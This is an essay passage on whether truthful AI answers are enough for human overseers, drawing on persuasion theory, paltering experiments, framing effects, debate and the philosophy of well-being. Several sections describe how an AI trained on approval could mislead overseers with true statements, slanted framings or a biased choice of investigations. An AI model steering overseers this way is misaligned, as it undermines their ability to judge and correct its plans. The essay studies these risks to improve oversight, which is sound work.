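Suspicion forces sellers to disclose bad news (see "Facts that nobody thinks to ask about"), but it doesn't help this judge, because the prosecutor has reported everything. A stricter standard would help. If the judge announces in advance that they will convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can get at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33 convictions per 100 defendants. Thirty of those convicted are guilty, and the judge is right about 97% of the time. But the judge has to keep to the standard even when an honest test leaves guilt 80% likely and convicting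 seems more likely to be right than acquitting.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that someone in the prosecutor's position can generally gain if the listener wouldn't already do what the prosecutor wants and a slight change in the listener's beliefs wouldn't change that. Overseers who reject plans unless they see a good reason to approve them are in the judge's position. The danger is greatest if the AI decides what to investigate. An AI that chooses which simulations to run before recommending a plan could pick ones that a bad plan is likely to pass, then report every result faithfully. Asking for the AI's best guess wouldn't fully solve this, because it may never have run the simulation that would have changed that guess.

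### Misleading without a false word

People often mislead each other more simply by *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company whose sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year. When asked about next year, the manager replies that sales have grown consistently for a decade.

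In the main test, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth at most $44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, and students earned more real money for selling at a higher price. Each student asked whether the buyer planned commercial development. The buyer did plan it, and either admitted it, lied, or said something like "We have only ever developed residential property before."

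| Buyer's reply | Sellers who then expected commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The true but misleading reply worked almost as well as the lie, and the differences between those two rows could be due to chance. The misled students trusted the buyer about as much as the others did until they learned the buyer's real plans, and then their trust fell sharply. So raters would mark an AI's answers down for paltering only if they eventually found out about it.

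Some other work by one co-author, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of data fabrication. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for the paper, three of her four co-authors say she did not help collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

A rule against lying may push people towards paltering. In another of Rogers and colleagues' experiments, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Of those who could choose between the truth and a lie, 55% lied. Of those who could choose between the truth and an accurate remark about how well the car had started in the cold last week, 71% chose the remark, even though it gave them a smaller chance of a bonus than the lie gave the others. Forbidding an AI to state falsehoods could have a similar effect if its training still rewards it for getting its way, because a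 capable AI could mislead people with true statements instead.

The buyer's reply in the land experiment was true, but it didn't answer the question. Under the sufficiency claim, a truthful answer has to be the AI's best guess at the answer to the overseer's question, which here would have been "yes". So the claim excludes the plainest kind of paltering, as long as overseers insist on direct answers. But an AI could still steer an overseer by what it adds after the "yes", or by how it answers a broad request such as "Tell me about this plan."

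An AI can also rely on a false belief that the overseer already holds. Suppose an overseer wrongly thinks a pump is new, and the AI truthfully says that new pumps of this model last 20 years. The overseer concludes that this pump will last 20 years. If a different AI had earlier given the impression that the pump was new, it would be hard to hold either AI responsible for the mistake.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

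In the largest experiments on persuasion by AI, the AI didn't have to be truthful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three of them, with 76,977 participants and 19 language models arguing about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

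The loss of accuracy is a warning about rewarding persuasion, but the claim that truthful answers are enough already assumes that the answers are accurate. The relevant question is how much a model could sway people with true claims alone. The researchers randomly assigned models different instructions, counted the factual claims that each set of instructions produced, and compared the counts with participants' attitudes afterwards. This is a good way to study whether more information persuades people, but it is less good for separating the effects of true and false information, because instructions that increase the number of claims can also change how many of them are wrong.

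A cleaner test would have the same model argue for the same position twice, once freely and once with a fact-checker deleting every false claim before anyone reads it. Any persuasion left in the fact-checked version would come from true statements and how the model chose and arranged them. Some of that persuasion would be harmless, since people should change their minds when they learn relevant facts. To find the harmful part, researchers would also need to know what participants would think after hearing the true statements the model left out.

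Fact-checking each claim separately can't provide that. The researchers rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100 and counted those above 50 as accurate. The buyer's remark about residential property would have scored very well.

### Misleading about what?

Almost any true answer leaves some wrong impressions, so an AI told never to mislead has to judge which of them matter (see "Facts that nobody thinks to ask about"). This is hard partly because people draw conclusions from someone's choice to say something, as well as from the statement itself. Suppose an AI reports every hour that all the pumps are normal, and one night it reports only that somebody has repainted the turbine hall. The engineer on duty will start to worry about the pumps, even if the report is accurate and the pumps are fine. "I don't know" can mislead in the same way when it comes from an AI that usually knows.

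Pruss (2021) gives an example in which a true belief misleads someone who reasons well. A billion people take a very beneficial medicine, and about 200,000 of them would die in any given week anyway. A researcher samples 100,000 of them and, by an incredible coincidence, finds that 50,000 died within a week. The researcher now correctly believes that half the sample died and falsely believes that the medicine is dangerous. The two beliefs don't offset each other, because the false one could lead to many deaths, while the true one hardly matters except as evidence for the false one.

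Judging whether a statement misleads someone overall therefore requires weights. Suppose an AI tells a manager that a job candidate wears slippers to the office. The candidate is in fact both relaxed and punctual. Before hearing this, the manager thought it 50% likely that the candidate was relaxed and 70% likely that the candidate was punctual. Afterwards, those figures are 90% and 50%. One common measure of error is the square of the distance between a probability and the truth, which counts as 1 here because both things are true:

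- Relaxed: the error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, an improvement of 0.24.
- Punctual: the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, a loss of 0.16.

If the two traits matter equally, the remark made the manager's beliefs more accurate overall by 0.08. If punctuality matters twice as much as the other trait, the remark made them less accurate by 0.08. The facts and the manager's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the AI can't tell whether the remark is misleading without knowing what the manager cares about.

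This argument is right about open-ended requests, but it matters less for narrow questions. An overseer who asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has shown the AI which belief matters, and a plain "no" is unlikely to damage any other important belief. The AI also doesn't need exact weights to avoid gross errors. Knowing that people want to stay alive is enough to see that the medicine report needs a warning. The argument is strongest when several concerns compete, as in a long list of side effects, or when people would disagree about which ones matter.

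An AI that knows a particular overseer well enough to avoid misleading them would also know which true statements would sway them. Whether that is a problem depends on what the AI was rewarded for in training.

### Guarding against a slanted answer

Even an AI with no stake in a choice will sometimes describe a plan in a way that changes the decision. Suppose one in 20 true descriptions of a bad plan would get it approved. An AI that ignores approval when describing plans will use one of these about 5% of the time. A training process that rewards approval can try many descriptions and keep the ones that work. If it tries 100, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

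**Letting overseers choose the questions.** When overseers ask specific questions and insist on direct answers, the AI has little room to mislead them with true statements. This works well with an AI that has no aim of its own, and fairly well with one trained on approval, if that AI is honest. Overseers would also need to choose, or at least inspect, the investigations behind the answers, since the prosecutor's advantage came from choosing the test.

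The wording of an overseer's question can also steer the choice. An overseer who asks how many people a programme will save has already framed the disease problem before the AI answers. In a 1941 study that Klein and colleagues describe, 62% of Americans answered "no" when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Their project reproduced this effect. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people may answer more accurately if they say which option they prefer in light of a particular argument. That could encourage more careful thought, but it also lets whoever picks the argument influence the answer.

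Overseers could describe each plan in several ways, show the versions to different people, and approve the plan only if a majority prefers it under every wording. This would catch the disease problem, where the majority changed with the wording. But the rule needs a safe fallback for when the wordings disagree, and in the disease problem 600 people would die if the overseers did nothing. The rule also takes more of the overseers' limited time.

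Gaines tested a third version that mentioned both lives saved and deaths. People who read it chose the sure programme slightly more often than people who read only about lives saved, and clearly more often than people who read only about deaths. The combined description therefore didn't produce a result between the other two, and it isn't obvious that it was more neutral than either.

Sometimes one wording is plainly better, and overseers should follow it instead of waiting for agreement. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once:

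1. A sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
2. A sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. Only 3% chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and offered the two combinations to another group, all 86 people chose the better one. Overseers who approve an AI's actions one at a time could make the same mistake, but could avoid it by asking for the combined result.

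Comparing different wordings should catch much of the accidental slant in answers from an AI that has no aim. If the AI was trained on approval, the comparison helps only if somebody else writes the descriptions, because otherwise the AI may learn to supply several versions that all favour the same plan.

**Letting a rival AI reframe the answer.** If the first AI says that 200 people will be saved, a rival that wins by changing the overseer's mind has a reason to point out that 400 will die. It could also ask what the first AI chose not to test. In the prosecutor example, a defence lawyer who could order another test would have good reason to do so, because the defendant is as likely to be innocent as guilty and any further evidence of innocence would lead to an acquittal. A rival is therefore most useful against an AI trained on approval. An AI with no aim is less likely to leave out the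 other side systematically, so a rival adds less and may introduce its own slant.

But the rival is also trying to win, and it may do so with a more effective frame instead of a fairer one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that debate could amplify a judge's biases. If a judge readily accepts statements that fit a prejudice, both debaters may learn to appeal to it, and neither gains by objecting. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, rhetorical devices influenced verdicts even though an opponent argued the other side.

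**Training for accurate beliefs.** Developers could reward the AI for how accurate people's beliefs are after they read its answers. This directly addresses paltering, since the sellers who heard about residential property ended up badly wrong about the buyer's plans. If the AI would otherwise be trained on approval, developers would have to replace the approval reward with this one. If they only added it, the AI could still gain by misleading people whenever that raised its approval reward more than it lowered its accuracy reward.

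Developers would have to decide which beliefs to test and how much each one counts, which would require knowing a lot about what overseers value. If they tested only a few, the AI might improve those beliefs and make the rest worse, as the town in the earlier example gained housing and lost its woodland. Rough weights might be enough for an AI with no aim beyond answering, because nothing in its training would push it to exploit the gaps.

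Even perfect weights wouldn't remove framing effects. Some students read about 200 survivors and others about 400 deaths, and the wording changed what most of them chose, even though all of them could have answered every question about the two programmes correctly.

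## Whether full information settles what a person wants

A person may hear every relevant fact about a plan, fairly worded, and still not know whether to choose it. Truthful answers are enough only if the person's preferences, given those facts, settle the choice. They usually do when the plan would not change the person's tastes, because the facts then show how to get more of what the person already likes. This is less clear when the plan would change those tastes.

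Suppose Nina plays the cello in an amateur quartet and has frequent headaches. A treatment would end the headaches, but it would also leave her indifferent to music and make her love swimming in cold lakes. An honest AI tells her everything that would follow. She would sell the cello within a year, drift away from the quartet and make new friends at the lake. It also tells her how she would rate each life out of ten:

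| | Music and headaches | Swimming and no headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Nina today | 8 | 3 |
| Nina after the treatment | 3 | 9 |

If she refuses, she will go on rating her life at 8. Nina believes all of this. She is inclined to refuse, but she wonders whether that is only because she doesn't yet have the tastes that would make her glad to have accepted.

### What a better-informed self would advise

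On the *full-information account* of a person's good, what is good for someone is roughly what they would want for themselves if they knew all the facts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an idealized version, A+, of an actual person, A. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A and A's surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and never picks the wrong means to an end. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were about to take A's place. Railton asks what A+ wants for A, rather than for A+, because the two may need different things. For example, A+ has no use for more information but may well want A to get some.

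Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. An honest AI could give Lonnie the same guidance in one sentence, because Lonnie already wanted to feel better and only needed to learn how. Lonnie might still crave milk after learning this, but Railton expects that Lonnie would then see a reason not to drink it.

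The philosopher David Enoch questions why informed wants should count for more than actual ones. People put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. But if things are good for people only because they want them, there seems to be no correct answer for their wants to match, and so no reason to improve the wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire based on a false picture isn't for the thing as it is. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing they are incompatible, wants a marriage she can't have. This is a good reason to value truthful answers, which correct false pictures without telling anyone what to care about.

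*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes reflective equilibrium as a target for alignment. This is a similar idea, since it means the answers people would give if their limitations were removed. Some answers also depend on the community. For example, in a game where one player entrusts money to another, the right amount to return may differ from place to place.

Railton's version is meant to avoid a problem with relying on what an informed person wants for themselves. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self wants a hard theorem to work on, but that is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer. Developers could avoid this by asking what the informed self would advise the actual person to do.

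A deeper difficulty is that facts and values are hard to separate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that even a rule that mentions gender relies on a system's ability to recognise gender, and that some commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men were wrong about Black women up to 34% of the time. Nina faces this problem when she asks, "Will the treatment harm me?" Whether losing her love of music counts as harm or just a change depends partly on what matters to her, so the AI can't answer from medical facts alone.

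The same paper cites the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human is "a neoclassically rational entity" inside an error-prone shell. If Sugden is right, removing Nina's errors might not uncover a consistent set of preferences, and reflective equilibrium might not be well defined for her.

### Comparing lives that nobody can know together

To advise Nina, her informed self would have to know both lives vividly. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, largely because nobody could know all their possible lives in this way. Part of what makes a life good is how it feels to the person living it, and some experiences feel as they do only because the person hasn't had others. In Sobel's example, someone who tried out all their possible first kisses would experience only one of them without having been kissed before.

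*Against utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's paper, distinguishes two ways an informed self might try out the lives. It could live them one after another and remember each. Nina's informed self would then enter the lake still in love with music, and would feel a loss that the treated Nina wouldn't. The informed self could instead forget everything before each new life and recall them all at the end. Each life would then feel as it does to the person living it, but someone with particular tastes would still have to compare them afterwards, and that person's verdict might change over time.

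Sobel has since become more hopeful. In *From Valuing to Value*, a review of Sobel's 2016 book of the same name, Bramble describes two replies that now tempt Sobel. One is to compare lives only two at a time. The other is to judge each life separately by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has while living it, which might give a score such as 74%. Bramble doubts that comparing pairs would produce a detailed ranking. He also doubts that people can have well-informed preferences about their own life if they know little about the alternatives.

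Comparing lives two at a time helps Nina somewhat, since she has only two to compare, but she still has to feel each one with tastes that the other excludes. Scoring each life separately avoids that conflict, but a treatment that made Nina want only what she already had would score 100%. An AI searching for the highest score would therefore favour plans that make people want less.

Many comparisons are much easier than Nina's. One contributor to the forum discussion compares a day of reading a good book with a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, and nobody needs to live through both to choose. Another replies that settling one easy case doesn't show that every case has an answer. Easy cases matter more for overseers than for a general theory of well-being, because overseers only have to choose among the plans in front of them.

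### Whether the informed person speaks for Nina

Suppose the AI reports that a fully informed Nina would advise her to accept. Nina might answer that this person isn't really her. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised this objection in 1995, and Shemmer sets it out. If something is good for a person, learning that their informed self wants it for them should motivate them at least somewhat. But the informed self has abilities and experiences that the actual person lacks, and may seem like a stranger. Rosati also worries that so much new information could change someone's character for the worse. She still allows that people can defer to the informed view if it addresses the concerns that made them look for a better one.

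Shemmer adds the case of an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. This informed self wants the actual person to convert too, though the actual person has no reason to. Shemmer therefore proposes limiting the informed self to advice it could justify, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone that person reasonably trusts. He argues that even this version doesn't quite match the ordinary idea of what is good for someone.

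The proposal still seems useful as a practical test, because Nina can ask the AI why her informed self would accept. If the AI said that her headaches would eventually stop her from playing, the advice would be based on something she cares about. If it said only that the informed Nina had felt the joy of swimming and now preferred it, the change would be something like a conversion. Nina could reasonably ignore that advice, but then the test would not have told her whether to accept.

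Sobel thinks worries about alien advice are often overdone. People happily ask locals which restaurants are good, and someone who would love butter pecan ice cream has a connection to it before trying it. Nina has no such connection to the lake, because without the treatment she could swim every day and still dislike it.

### What other patients can't tell her

Nina could also ask people who have had the treatment. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of a book about such choices, Paul (2014) imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends are already vampires and love it, but they can't explain to a human what it is like. The friends' recommendation is also hard to use, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

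Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes their core preferences. The main real-life example of both is having a first child. A case closer to Nina's is a man who has always been deaf, has built much of his life around the Deaf community, and is considering a cochlear implant.

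To choose by expected utility, people need a value for each possible result. Paul argues that the value of such an experience depends on what it is like, which people can't know beforehand. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) calls this "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value". If that value can't be supplied, an AI could tell Nina everything that words can convey and she still couldn't calculate the expected utility.

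In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. They imagine a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and thousands of people have tried it and all greatly valued it. Going in would clearly be rational. Most people also know enough about torture to avoid it without having experienced it.

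The method works with mixed reports too. Suppose half of the people who try durian, a pungent fruit, quite like it and the other half feel slightly sick. If liking it is worth 6 to a diner and feeling sick is worth −2, the durian has an expected value of

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2,

so the diner should choose it over a pineapple worth 1. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Almost any decision, even accepting a first date, has some chance of leading to an experience the person has never had.

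According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that people who rely on others' ratings aren't basing their choice on what the experience would be like for them, so the choice isn't authentically theirs. Paul suggests deciding instead by whether one wants to discover who one will become. The encyclopedia also describes a problem Sarah Moss raises about the ratings. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who doesn't know which group she will belong to can't rely on the first figure. An AI that knew Nina well could help by working out which patients she most resembled.

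Dougherty and colleagues seem right that people can estimate an experience's value well without knowing what it is like, and a capable AI should estimate it better than a few enthusiastic friends. But the closet and the durian don't change what the person likes. Nina already has an accurate estimate of how much she would enjoy the swimming life, but she doesn't know how much that enjoyment should count, because the rating of 9 comes from someone with different tastes.

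### Whose ratings count

Nina should refuse if she goes by today's ratings, since 8 is higher than 3, but accept if she goes by how she would rate each life while living it, since 9 is higher than 8. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends the second approach. It argues that how someone would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for them.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. It combines the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight, somewhat as a group might combine the preferences of its members. Leaving out Nina's past, let *w* be the weight on today's ratings and 1 − *w* the weight on the ratings she will give later. Accepting is then worth

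3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*,

while refusing is worth 8 whatever the weight. So she should accept only if *w* is less than one sixth. The AI can supply every number in this calculation except *w*. The calculation also assumes that a 9 from the treated Nina means as much as a 9 would today. Paul objects that such comparisons are difficult, and that the method treats people's future selves as if they were other people.

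Some people would give a changed self no weight. Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. A truthful forecast that he will be a contented landowner wouldn't reassure him.

A defender of the sufficiency claim could say that "what people want" means what they want now. Then *w* is 1, and Nina should refuse. This gives a definite answer and protects people from an AI that satisfies them by altering them. But it would also count against many changes that people are later glad of, such as a bored teenager coming to love books. Nina's present wants probably also include some concern for her future self, whose tastes may differ from her own, and she may be unable to decide how much concern she has.

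### Incomplete, unstable and newly created preferences

Nina's indecision could have several causes, and truthful answers help with some more than others. Her preferences may be *incomplete*, meaning that she neither prefers one life to the other nor finds them equally good. Offering her $100 to accept is one way to check. If she found the two lives exactly equal, she would accept, so if she is still torn, she didn't find them equal. If she is torn because she lacks a fact, such as how bad the headaches will get, a truthful answer can settle the matter. If she would still be torn after learning everything, the AI can tell her so, which at least saves her from looking for a decisive fact that doesn't exist.

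Her preferences may instead be *unstable*, changing from one occasion to another even when the facts she knows stay the same. If she would accept on six mornings out of ten, the AI can tell her that, and she can wait to see whether her preference settles. Instability is harder to handle when it depends on the order in which she learns things. Railton suggests that people could approach full information through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on what they want. The series leads to a single result only if the order doesn't matter, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

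Suppose Nina would end up refusing if she first heard about losing the quartet, but accepting if she first heard about losing the headaches. Then the question "What would I want if I knew everything?" has no single answer, so it falls outside narrow elicitation. The AI can truthfully tell her that the answer depends on the order in which she hears the facts. This warns her not to trust either decision much, but someone still has to tell her one of the facts first.

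The information may also *create* a preference. Railton treats this as a measurement problem, because the knowledge people need to find out what they want may change what they want. For example, the AI might describe the lake so vividly that Nina, who had been content with music, begins to long for the lake. Before the description, her best option was worth 8 to her. She now rates accepting at 7 and refusing at 6, because if she refused she would keep thinking about what she had missed. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it takes the chooser's values as fixed.

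Nina can protect herself to some extent by asking beforehand, "How would hearing this change what I want?" An honest AI could warn her about the longing. It is harder to say whether she should then act on the longing, since the description may have shown her something worth wanting. If an equally accurate and vivid account of the quartet's next concert would have produced the opposite longing, her new preference depends more on the choice of description than on the facts, which is some reason to doubt it. An AI trained on approval would tend to choose descriptions that make people want its own plan.

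### When the choice can stay open

A defender can reply that Nina doesn't need a settled preference, because if both lives are good, she will have a good life either way. Railton makes a similar point about A+, who might find several options equally appealing, which would make the idea of a person's good "just pluralistic". *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* likewise says that solving alignment doesn't require an answer to every question.

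This reply works well for incomplete preferences. It is enough for avoiding catastrophe, because Nina would reject a treatment that tortured her for life whatever her tastes. It can also satisfy the most ambitious version of the sufficiency claim, that people get what they would want on reflection. If Nina would find two lives acceptable on reflection, either one meets that standard.

Overseers still need to be careful when they make a series of such choices. Suppose the clinic offers Nina $100 to stay off the treatment, and she is still undecided. She gives up the $100 and signs up. The next day she cancels, which seems just as reasonable, but the clinic has withdrawn its offer. She ends up off the treatment and without the $100, although she never swapped an option for one she liked less. People who approve an AI's plans one at a time could end up worse off in the same way. They can avoid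 this by comparing each new plan with the ones they have already given up.

The reply is weaker when an option is good by some of a person's possible standards but not by others. Today's Nina gives the swimming life only 3, so she wouldn't agree that she is choosing between two good lives. A six-month trial of the treatment, though it might look cautious, would almost certainly become permanent, because when Nina decided whether to go back she would love swimming and give her old life a 3 (see "Leaving the hard questions to people's later judgment").

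## Preferences about how results come about

Nina might also care how the decision about her treatment gets made. If the clinic treated her in her sleep and she woke up loving cold lakes, she would end up with the same life as if she had signed the consent form, but she could still resent not having been asked for years afterward. People often care how a result comes about and who chose it, so they can want one plan and reject another that leads to the same result. They couldn't tell those two plans apart from an accurate description of the result alone.

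### The best chair at the party

The economist Amartya Sen calls the end result of a choice its *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* is that result together with the process and choices that produced it. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives the example of a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted on that chair, but won't walk over and take it, because that would be rude. With invented numbers, the guest's preferences might look like this:

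| Who chooses | Chair | Worth to the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Most comfortable | 10 |
| Guest | Second most comfortable | 7 |
| Guest | Most comfortable | 4 |

The top and bottom rows have the same culmination outcome but very different values. Someone who watched only where the guest sat might conclude that the guest preferred the second chair, or was confused. Sen argues that the guest is still choosing the best available option, as long as preferences can cover the act of choosing and who makes the choice.

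Good manners also make the guest's choice depend on which other chairs are free. When three are free, the guest takes the middle one in comfort. If somebody removes the best chair, the middle one becomes the best, so the guest takes the plainest. This is a problem for the method in which debaters name two options and a judge picks the better one. Between any two chairs, the guest takes the less comfortable, so the plainest chair beats both of the others, even though the guest would take the middle one if all three were free. Describing the options more fully solves the problem, because the judge then compares "take the middle chair and leave the best one free" with "take the plainest chair and leave two better ones free".

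### The experience machine, rights and promises

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to write the novel and not just to feel as if they had. The two lives would feel the same, so the objection must be to how the experiences come about. Some of the reluctance may be attachment to the life people already have, since a person who had unknowingly spent 40 years in the machine might hesitate to leave it.

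The experience machine is a serious objection to judging plans by how life will seem, but only a weak objection to the claim that truthful answers about consequences are enough for people to get what they want. People considering a plan could ask, "Would this really happen, or would I only experience it?" Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) exists largely to get good answers to questions like this, including questions about how an appearance came about.

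Rights and promises are harder to handle. Nozick treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do even when breaking them would lead to fewer violations overall. In an example from Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. A person who accepts side constraints will refuse, even though killing the one would mean fewer violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a gentler case, in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. The common-sense view is that Abe should keep his promise, although two broken promises seem worse than one.

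Suppose Abe asks an honest AI how many promises each plan would break. It answers "one" and "two". If he picks the plan that breaks one, he does something he himself thinks is wrong. He also needed to ask whose promises each plan would break.

### How much people value the process

Economists call the well-being people get from a process, apart from its outcome, *procedural utility*. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, trace it to people's needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. They mention university staff who are unhappy with a decision they fully agree with, because nobody consulted them. In a 1993 study they review, people whose lawsuits had gone to arbitration could accept the award or go to trial. The size of the award affected their choice, but much less than whether they thought the procedure was fair.

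Sometimes a better result makes a plan less popular. Frey and colleagues describe research on where to put facilities that nobody wants nearby, such as nuclear waste sites. Offering money to residents of the chosen village reduced their support, apparently because the offer felt like a bribe. In another study, 900 people were asked how to choose a site for an unpleasant facility. Of these, 79% accepted negotiation, 39% a referendum and 32% a lottery, but only 20% accepted paying whichever place was willing to take it. These answers may not be purely about process, since people could have expected each method to pick a different place.

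The same difficulty affects a study of more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens much more direct say over laws than others. People were more satisfied with their lives in cantons with more direct democracy, and the effect was about three times larger for citizens than for foreigners, who can't vote. Frey and colleagues attribute most of the citizens' gain to having a say. But voters presumably choose policies that suit themselves, so foreigners may also have gained less from the resulting policies.

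In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used an experiment to separate the value of making a decision from the value of its outcome. One participant could keep control of a project or hand it to another. Whoever had control made the choices and decided how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The first participant stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person to hand over control. At that minimum, they should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

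This produced two gambles for each participant, one from keeping control and one from giving it up on the stated terms. The researchers later offered the same people both gambles as ordinary lotteries, with nothing left to decide, and measured how much money each was worth to them. If people cared only about the payoffs, the two lotteries would have been worth the same. On average, the lottery from giving up control was worth about 17% more, so participants must have demanded that much extra for giving up the decision.

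*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, a 2020 study in France and Japan, tested whether people want control because they desire independence from others, power or self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. This is a slight problem for the idea of an honest AI adviser. The adviser protects a person's independence by leaving the final decision to them, but a person who relies on its answers is no longer relying on themselves.

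People seem to want control over AI too. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own ideas, and in the other players could let an AI delegate act for them. All three used the same AI model, which bargained better than people. The adviser was the favourite of 44% of participants and the delegate of only 19%. But groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate, because players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its good proposals. Delegates also raised non-users' earnings by 21.6%.

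These players may have been giving up money for control, or they may have doubted that the AI would bargain well. Bartling and colleagues' lotteries rule out that kind of doubt, but the bargaining games don't. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people which tasks they would hand to AI agents at work and in everyday life. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. These answers show what people say they want, but not how much they would give up to get it.

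A premium of about 17% is large enough to matter, but someone who values control that much should still hand over a decision if the result would be 30% better. The experiment involved small sums and a stranger, though, and people might demand far more to give up decisions about their children or their government.

### Adding the process to the description

An overseer can ask factual questions about a process as well as its results. "Who chose this site?" and "Did anyone lie to the residents?" are as easy to ask as "Where will the waste go?" Frey and colleagues consider a similar objection to procedural utility, that it is just another outcome. They accept that anything people value can be called an outcome, but reply that economists in practice usually mean money and other tangible results. Overseers don't have to limit their questions to those results.

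Moral philosophers have developed this reply in detail. To *consequentialize* a moral theory is to restate its duties as a ranking of outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the restated version counts a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome. An act's outcome then includes everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually handle Abe's case by letting the ranking depend on who is choosing. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs, while a bystander has no such reason to prefer it.

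One mechanical way to restate a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. Critics call the result a gimmick. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists several philosophers who think any plausible theory can be restated this way, and names Brown as someone who disagrees.

Brown represents a moral theory as a rule that takes a person *i* and a set *A* of possible worlds that the person could bring about, and returns the permissible ones, R*ᵢ*(*A*). The theory is consequentialist if a single complete ranking of worlds always puts exactly the permissible ones at the top. Brown proves that this is true only if the theory meets three conditions:

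- **Agent neutrality:** R*ᵢ*(*A*) = R*ⱼ*(*A*), so any two people with the same options may choose the same things.
- **No moral dilemmas:** R*ᵢ*(*A*) is never empty, so something is always permissible.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is permissible and *y* is not when both are available, then *y* is never permissible in any situation where *x* is available.

Abe's duty to keep his own promises violates agent neutrality. An absolute ban on violating rights leads to a moral dilemma when every option violates some right. The polite guest violates dominance because the plainest chair is the wrong choice when all three are free but the right choice once the best is gone, even though the middle chair is available both times.

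Brown illustrates a failure of dominance with a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the highest well-being available. If the options offer 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so choosing 80 is wrong and choosing 100 is permissible. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cutoff falls to 80, and choosing 80 becomes permissible even though 100 is still available.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one defender, James Dreier, dismisses theories with unavoidable wrongdoing as implausible. Another reply ranks three forbidden options in a circle, so that each is worse than one of the others, but Brown's definition of a ranking excludes circles.

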